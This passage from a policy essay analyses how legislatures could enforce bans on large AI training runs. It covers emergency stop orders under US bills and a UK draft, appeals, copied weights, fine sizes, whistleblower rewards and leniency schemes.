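Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by an AI system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). Developers would also have to build in the ability to shut their systems down. This is useful for a model in public use, but not for a training run still in progress.

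The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary intervene before anything has gone wrong if there is a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must arise in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view and without a technical assessment. If the company asks for a hearing, an officer the Secretary picks may conduct it, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days. Until the Secretary makes the order final, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it, so a company could wait more than a month before a judge heard its other arguments.

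The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that its partly trained model, at 4 × 10^25, isn't a frontier model yet. A court would probably reject this, because the bill expressly covers development and its definition of a frontier developer includes one that has only "initiated the training". Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or is being trained" to the definition of a frontier model.

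The bill would also make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. This provision seems aimed at private letters like Lutnick's. But his letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary might be able to send a similar letter on the same ground.

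Section 26 of the UK draft fits a ban on training better than either American bill, because it lets officials act on a likely breach, even without an incident or an imminent catastrophic risk. It is also the least restrained of the four powers. Section 29 requires the Home Secretary to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, and to give Parliament reasons for renewing a direction. Neither requirement applies to a section 26 notice, which could in theory last ten years. A Home Secretary who suspected a breach would therefore have little reason to use section 29.

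People who ignore an order can also go to prison under all these powers except the AI Kill Switch Act's. The prosecution would have to prove that the company received the order and carried on, which is far easier than proving what it was trying to build.

### A tip on day 3

Suppose a country bans training runs above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company rents 100,000 chips and starts a 29-day run that will reach 10^26 FLOP, twice the limit. The chips add about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run will pass the limit on day 15. On day 3 an engineer sends the authorities a copy of the schedule.

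| Time | Criminal ban alone | With a power like section 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Police receive the schedule | The regulator receives the schedule |
| Days 4–5 | Detectives apply for a search warrant | Officials order the cloud company to preserve its logs, and compare them with the schedule |
| Day 6 | The run continues | Officials order the developer and the cloud company to stop, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
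| Day 15 | The run passes the limit | The company challenges the order in court |
| Day 29 | The model is finished | The model is about one-fifth trained |
| Year 3 | The trial ends, perhaps with forfeiture | There may be nothing to prosecute |

When the police learn of the run, the company hasn't yet exceeded the limit. Under the criminal ban alone, they could arrest the chief executive for attempting the offence, but that wouldn't stop the run. Police in England can seize computers as evidence, but they may not keep them if a copy would be enough, and a copy of the logs usually would be. The company could then use the finished model in-house while it waited for trial. If the trial ended three years later and training methods had improved threefold each year, any company could by then train an equally capable model with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the limit, so forfeiture would achieve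 very little.

Officials can issue a stop order without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt. They should send it to the cloud company as well as the developer, because the cloud company can cut off the developer's access to chips and has much less to gain from disobeying. ControlAI's draft sets a maximum of two years in prison for ignoring a notice, and the developer's executives might accept that risk if they thought the finished model was worth billions.

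The timetable assumes that officials can read a scheduler log and that a minister will sign an order within three days. If that took three weeks, the training run would be nearly complete.

### Appeals and mistaken orders

The schedule might have been out of date. If the company had since decided to stop at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the officials would have halted a legal run. A two-week halt would cost about $100 million in chip rental alone.

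The officials could weigh the two possible mistakes against each other. If p is the probability that the run is illegal, H is the average harm from letting an illegal run finish, and C is the cost of halting a legal one, an order is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

If C is $100 million and H is $900 million, officials should act when they are more than 10% sure. If H is $100 billion, they should act at about 0.1%, so almost any anonymous message would be enough, including one from a competitor. People who expect a catastrophe may accept that rule, but no developer could plan a project under it. This is a good reason for a statute to require specific evidence and to limit how long the first order lasts.

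An appeal can correct some errors. In 2013 safety inspectors issued a prohibition notice to Chevron because they decided that the stairs to the helicopter deck of its North Sea installation were dangerously corroded. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal could take the later tests into account and cancel the notice, even though the inspectors' decision might have been reasonable when they made it.

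A developer under ControlAI's draft would have no such appeal. It could ask the High Court for judicial review, but judges would mainly consider whether the Home Secretary acted lawfully and rationally, and they are usually reluctant to question a minister's judgment on national security. A company with excellent new evidence that its run was legal might therefore fail to get the notice cancelled. Parliament could add an appeal to a tribunal with technical members. It could also add compensation for companies wrongly stopped, which the 2008 Act already requires ministers to provide for when they let a regulator issue stop notices.

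### What if the weights have already been copied?

Even a prompt stop order can fail if someone has copied the model's parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in about 27 minutes.

The copy is more valuable the further training has gone. In the example, a copy from day 6 would save a foreign developer only a fifth of the work, and the developer would still need 100,000 chips for another 23 days. With a copy of the finished model, the developer would need far fewer chips, because running a model takes much less computation than training it. Stopping a run early therefore also limits the damage from copying.

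The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with copying by extending an order to later models trained largely on the weights or outputs of the forbidden one. That would cover an American company that renamed its model and carried on, but it would do little against a developer in a country that ignored American orders. Section 26 of the UK draft lets officials halt an activity but doesn't mention securing or deleting the weights. Section 29 might cover this, because it lets the Home Secretary require any other necessary and proportionate steps.

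### Officials who don't want to act

Stop orders depend on officials even more than prosecutions do, because under most of these laws only officials can issue one. The bureau behind the Anthropic letter could act within days against one company while leaving other powers almost unused. S&P Global cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

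One danger is that officials could use these powers selectively. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and Just Security reported speculation that officials had singled the company out. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Publishing the reasons for each order would make this harder. The FRONTIER Act would require final orders to be published, with some redactions, but provisional orders would go only to the company and congressional committees.

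A legislature could also require the regulator to issue an order or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, five days of receiving credible evidence of a banned run. Outsiders could then ask a court to intervene. American environmental law already lets citizens sue polluters when the government does nothing, but they usually have to give 60 days' notice first. A 29-day training run could finish a month before that notice period ended.

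## What penalties and rewards would make compliance pay?

A stop order doesn't switch anything off by itself. A developer that receives one can weigh the cost of ignoring it against the value of the finished model, and a developer that nobody has noticed yet can weigh the ban in the same way. In the standard economic model of crime, breaking the law doesn't pay if

p × S > G,

where p is the probability of a sanction, S is the size of the sanction, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

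Suppose a forbidden model would earn a developer $2 billion more than the best legal one. At the invented 6% conviction rate used earlier, the fine would have to exceed about $33 billion (2 / 0.06). If the authorities punished half of all offenders, a fine above $4 billion would be enough.

If the court also takes the model away, a punished developer loses G as well as S. The condition becomes p × (S + G) > G, or S > G × (1 − p) / p. If p is 6%, the fine would still have to exceed about $31 billion, but if p is 50%, the minimum fine drops from $4 billion to $2 billion. Taking the model therefore adds little deterrence if the authorities rarely catch anyone.

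A legislature can't make up for a low probability of punishment just by raising the fine. A company can't pay more than it owns, so if the developer has $20 billion in assets, no fine will outweigh a $2 billion gain unless the probability of being fined is above 10%. Delay also weakens the deterrent. A company that discounts future money at 20% a year would treat a $10 billion fine three years away like one of about $5.8 billion today.

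Executives act on their own estimates of p and G, which may be wrong. An executive who expects the first company with superintelligence to dominate the world economy would put G in the trillions of dollars, and no fine could outweigh that. The authorities would have to stop the training run or threaten her with personal punishment.

### Does certainty deter more than severity?

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling S. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that, in practice, the chance of getting caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences even longer has little effect. In one study he discusses, David Lee and Justin McCrary found that young offenders in Florida barely changed their offending when they turned 18, even though their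 expected sentences rose sharply.

Most of this research concerns burglary, theft and similar crimes, which people often commit on impulse. A company planning a $200 million training run will have lawyers who study the penalties, so the severity of those penalties may matter more to it than to an impulsive offender.

Still, the evidence on companies also suggests that regular enforcement matters. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the next year, and the fine deterred other mills almost as much as the one that paid it. Mills had to report their own discharges, so regulators usually knew about violations already, and the fine showed other mills that the regulator would act on them.

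Raising p, the chance that a violator is caught, should cost less for frontier training than for burglary, because there are only a few developers and large data centres to watch. If Nagin's findings also apply to AI bans, legislators would deter more violations by funding inspectors than by raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

Prison can deter executives in a way that company fines can't, because shareholders pay the fines. But a likely one-year sentence would probably worry an executive more than a remote chance of twenty years.

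### Comparing the penalties

The laws and bills in the table punish different things. California's SB 53 punishes failures such as not publishing a safety framework. The two emergency-power bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, mainly punish companies that ignore an order. S. 2938, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, punishes developers that refuse to take part in a federal testing programme. The last column assumes a 29-day breach by a company with a turnover of $20 billion in the previous year.

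| Law or bill | Penalty for a company | Longest prison sentence | Fine for the 29-day breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | None | Up to $1 million for one violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | None | Up to $1.4 billion |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | None | At least $29 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $10 million per violation per day | 10 years, for wilful violations | Up to $290 million for one violation |
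| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $20 million a day | None | Up to $580 million |
| UK draft | Up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, plus a daily fine | Life | Up to about $2.1 billion |
| S. 5493 | Dissolution or loss of authorisation, and forfeiture | 20 years | No fixed amount reported |

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day but no maximum, so a judge would have little guidance on how far above the minimum to go.

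Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would already know about the run when they issued the order, so p would be close to 1 and the developer could compare the fine directly with its gain. At $10 million a day, fines over 29 days would total $290 million, far below the $2 billion gain. To exceed the gain in that time, the fine would have to be at least $69 million a day. But if the order also forbids the developer to use the finished model, the fines continue for as long as the developer uses it. At $10 million a day, they would reach $2 billion after 200 days. The Secretary would have to renew the final order once to keep the ban on use in force that long.

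ControlAI's draft of the UK bill has a mistake in its penalties for lesser offences. Section 20 sets the fine for offences under section 13(7), but failing to take precautions is an offence under section 13(9), so the draft, read literally, sets no fine for it. Suppliers that fail to keep their customer registers face a civil penalty, which must be proportionate but has no stated maximum.

### Fines based on last year's turnover

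The UK draft bases the 10% on the company's turnover in the business year before the offence. If turnover grows by a factor of k in a year, a fine of 10% of last year's turnover is only (10/k)% of this year's.

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Both figures scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year. Since OpenAI was growing, its actual turnover for 2025 was probably well below $20 billion.

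If these figures are roughly right, the maximum fine for an offence in autumn 2026 would be about $2 billion, less than 3% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time. If the fine were based on current revenue instead, it could reach $7 billion. The draft also allows an additional daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but doesn't specify which year's turnover applies. The maximum would be about $2.7 million a day on annual turnover of $20 billion, or $9.6 million a day on $70 billion.

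The date of the run could also matter, because the draft treats a continuing offence as a new one each day. If the run continued past New Year, prosecutors could argue that fines for the January days should be based on the higher turnover of 2026. A developer whose business year ends in December would have a reason to finish the run before January.

A developer with no sales, as Safe Superintelligence was when it raised billions of dollars, would fare best, because its maximum fine under the main formula would be £18 million. That is about $24 million, the cost of renting 100,000 chips for a little over three days. A large company might get the same result by putting the training run in a new subsidiary, because the draft refers to the turnover of the "person" who commits the offence. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same two figures, £18 million and 10%, but bases the percentage on the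 whole group's revenue when related companies are jointly liable.

European competition law also caps fines at 10% of turnover, but it uses turnover in the year before the decision rather than the year before the offence. The cap would be much higher for a developer that grew quickly during a three-year trial. Parliament could instead set the maximum at several times the cost of the training run, which would also cover companies without revenue.

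### Would anyone use the harshest penalties?

Sanders and Casar promised a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate S. 5493. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forcing a company to dissolve, which cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The phrase was still in use when the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, according to ExecutiveGov, but Tom's Guide describes the penalty as a loss of authorisation to operate. These penalties differ because a company that lost only its authorisation to develop advanced AI could continue to sell other products.

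The sponsors also compare the 20-year sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their bill is more lenient, since federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making a nuclear weapon.

American courts rarely dissolve a large organisation. In 2020 New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association over alleged financial misconduct by its leaders. The judge threw out that part of the case in 2022 because he thought the allegations, even if true, didn't justify dissolution.

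Prosecutors can destroy a company without asking for its dissolution, though. In March 2002 they charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, with obstruction of justice after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron. A jury convicted the firm that June, and the sentence was a $500,000 fine and probation. But many clients had already left, and a firm with a felony conviction could no longer audit listed companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not properly told the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

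American prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements much more often after Andersen's collapse. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that let Mexican drug cartels launder money. Republican staff of a House committee later reported that senior officials, fearing the effect on the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank. Boeing, a major military supplier, also avoided a conviction over two crashes of its 737 MAX that killed 346 people. A judge dismissed the criminal charge in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest.

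Officials may have overestimated the danger of convicting companies. Gabriel Markoff (2013) found that no publicly traded company convicted in American courts from 2001 to 2010 failed because of the conviction. Andersen was unusual because its business depended on a licence and a reputation for honesty. A frontier developer that needed a federal charter would be similarly vulnerable. But hospitals, banks and the armed forces might all be using its models, so a government would probably hesitate to dissolve a company such as OpenAI, just as officials hesitated to charge HSBC.

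Jurors may also hesitate to convict if the penalty seems too harsh. In early nineteenth-century England forgery carried the death penalty, and many jurors refused to convict. In 1830 bankers from more than 200 towns petitioned Parliament to abolish it, because they thought a milder punishment would protect their money better. A modern jury might look for reasons to doubt an engineer's guilt if the engineer faced life imprisonment for a training run that hurt nobody.

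Severe penalties can also give offenders a reason to go further. If exceeding a FLOP limit by 1% and exceeding it tenfold both lead to dissolution, a company that has passed the limit by accident faces no further penalty for continuing.

Supporters of a 20-year maximum can reply that prosecutors would seldom ask for it and would use it mainly in negotiations. An executive facing 20 years has a strong reason to plead guilty to a lesser charge and testify against her superiors. This is a good argument for a long maximum sentence for individuals, but it doesn't support dissolving companies, since a company can't be imprisoned or testify against its competitors. Instead of dissolution, a legislature could authorize a five-year ban on training models and an appointed monitor for convicted companies, which prosecutors would find easier to request.

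### Paying informants

Rewards for informants increase p. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid informants 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person.

The scheme also attracts a lot of useless reports. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. But good informants seem to make cases stronger. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that enforcement actions over false financial reporting led to higher penalties and longer prison sentences when a whistleblower was involved. This may be partly because whistleblowers tend to report the worst frauds.

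In 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators advised against rewarding informants because they saw no evidence that payments produced more or better information. But in November 2025 the British tax authority began offering informants 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in large cases.

Rewards for reporting could help at a frontier laboratory because many employees would know about a banned run, but those employees would share reasons to stay quiet. They have the same employer, the same lawyers advise them not to report, and a fall in the company's value would hurt all of them. If 300 employees knew, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Because their decisions aren't independent, the real chance is probably lower. None of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies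 is known to have reported him.

Some employees would need protection more than payment. The Los Angeles Times quoted a statement supporting S. 5493 in which Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome of the current path of AI development is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that already has a strong reason to report a banned run. But a developer planning one would know this too, and could keep that person off the project.

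Money matters more for the colleagues who remain. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in company shares, which would become worthless if the authorities dissolved the company. An award of 10% to 30% of a $290 million fine would pay her $29 million to $87 million, so she would gain by reporting even if she never worked in the industry again.

Copying the SEC's formula, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty, would reward them for waiting. If a whistleblower reports a training run on day 3 and officials stop it before it breaks the law, there is no fine and she gets nothing. Once a fine of $10 million a day has started, each further day she waits adds $1 million to $3 million to her award. A ban on training should instead reward early reports, for example with an award that starts at $20 million and shrinks with every week of the run. The government would have to pay this from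 a fund, since there might be no penalty to take it from.

Section 24 of the UK draft offers whistleblowers no financial reward. It relies on anonymous channels, the protections of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (under which dismissed whistleblowers can claim compensation), and new criminal offences for employers who retaliate. It grants immunity from prosecution only to people who acted in good faith and "took reasonable steps to prevent breaches", a condition that is hard to meet for an engineer who had no authority to prevent them. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but it mainly covers staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer who schedules the chips might not qualify.

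### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have had considerable success with rewarding offenders who confess. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid prosecution if it cooperates. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for companies that confess before an investigation starts, and extended it to their cooperating employees. Applications then rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

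The European Commission has a similar policy. In 2016 it fined a cartel of truck makers €2.9 billion, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

More confessions could mean more cartels, so the number of leniency applications doesn't prove that leniency works. Nathan Miller (2009) found that American authorities discovered more cartels immediately after the 1993 change to their leniency policy, and then fewer than before it. This is what we would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. More recently, applications have fallen in many countries, perhaps because customers sue the companies that confess. Such lawsuits would be a smaller problem for AI training, where a banned run might have no identifiable victims.

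Leniency works because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. A developer has a partner to fear if it rents its chips, but not if it owns them and pays for its own run. Suppose a cloud company would earn $209 million from a banned run and would be fined $2 billion if the authorities found out. If they have a 5% chance of discovering the run on their own, the company's expected fine is $100 million, which is less than it would earn, so it keeps quiet. Now suppose the developer also uses a second supplier, which has a 30% chance of confessing first. The first supplier's risk of being fined rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or about 34%, and its expected fine rises to about $670 million. That is more than it would earn from the run, so if the first to confess pays no fine, the first supplier should give up the contract and call the authorities.

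Section 23 of the UK draft would only weakly encourage suppliers to be the first to report. It offers "reduction of liability" to anyone who materially helps the authorities identify, investigate or prosecute someone else's offence before coming under investigation themselves. But it reserves no extra benefit for the first to report, so a supplier could wait to see whether others seemed likely to come forward. Full immunity for the first supplier and a small discount for later ones would give suppliers a reason to report quickly.

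### Reporting one's own accidents

Section 23 is mainly meant to encourage developers to report accidents. The best-known scheme of this kind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents or criminal offences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. It has received more than two million of them, though nobody knows how many crashes they prevented.

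ControlAI's draft has the Home Secretary set up the self-reporting scheme and lets the same official suspend the developer's work. Developers might report more if a separate body received the reports, as in aviation. But if that body kept the reports confidential, it couldn't warn the Home Secretary about a dangerous model, so the scheme would need an exception for urgent risks.

A legislature can reward offenders for confessing and still punish the offence. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed that an offender will report itself if the penalty for confessing is slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent. If a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of a $2 billion fine, it should confess if the penalty for doing so is under $400 million, and a penalty just below that amount would deter it almost as much as before. If it thinks the chance is 1%, it will confess only if the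 penalty is below $20 million, which is less than the cost of renting the chips for three days.
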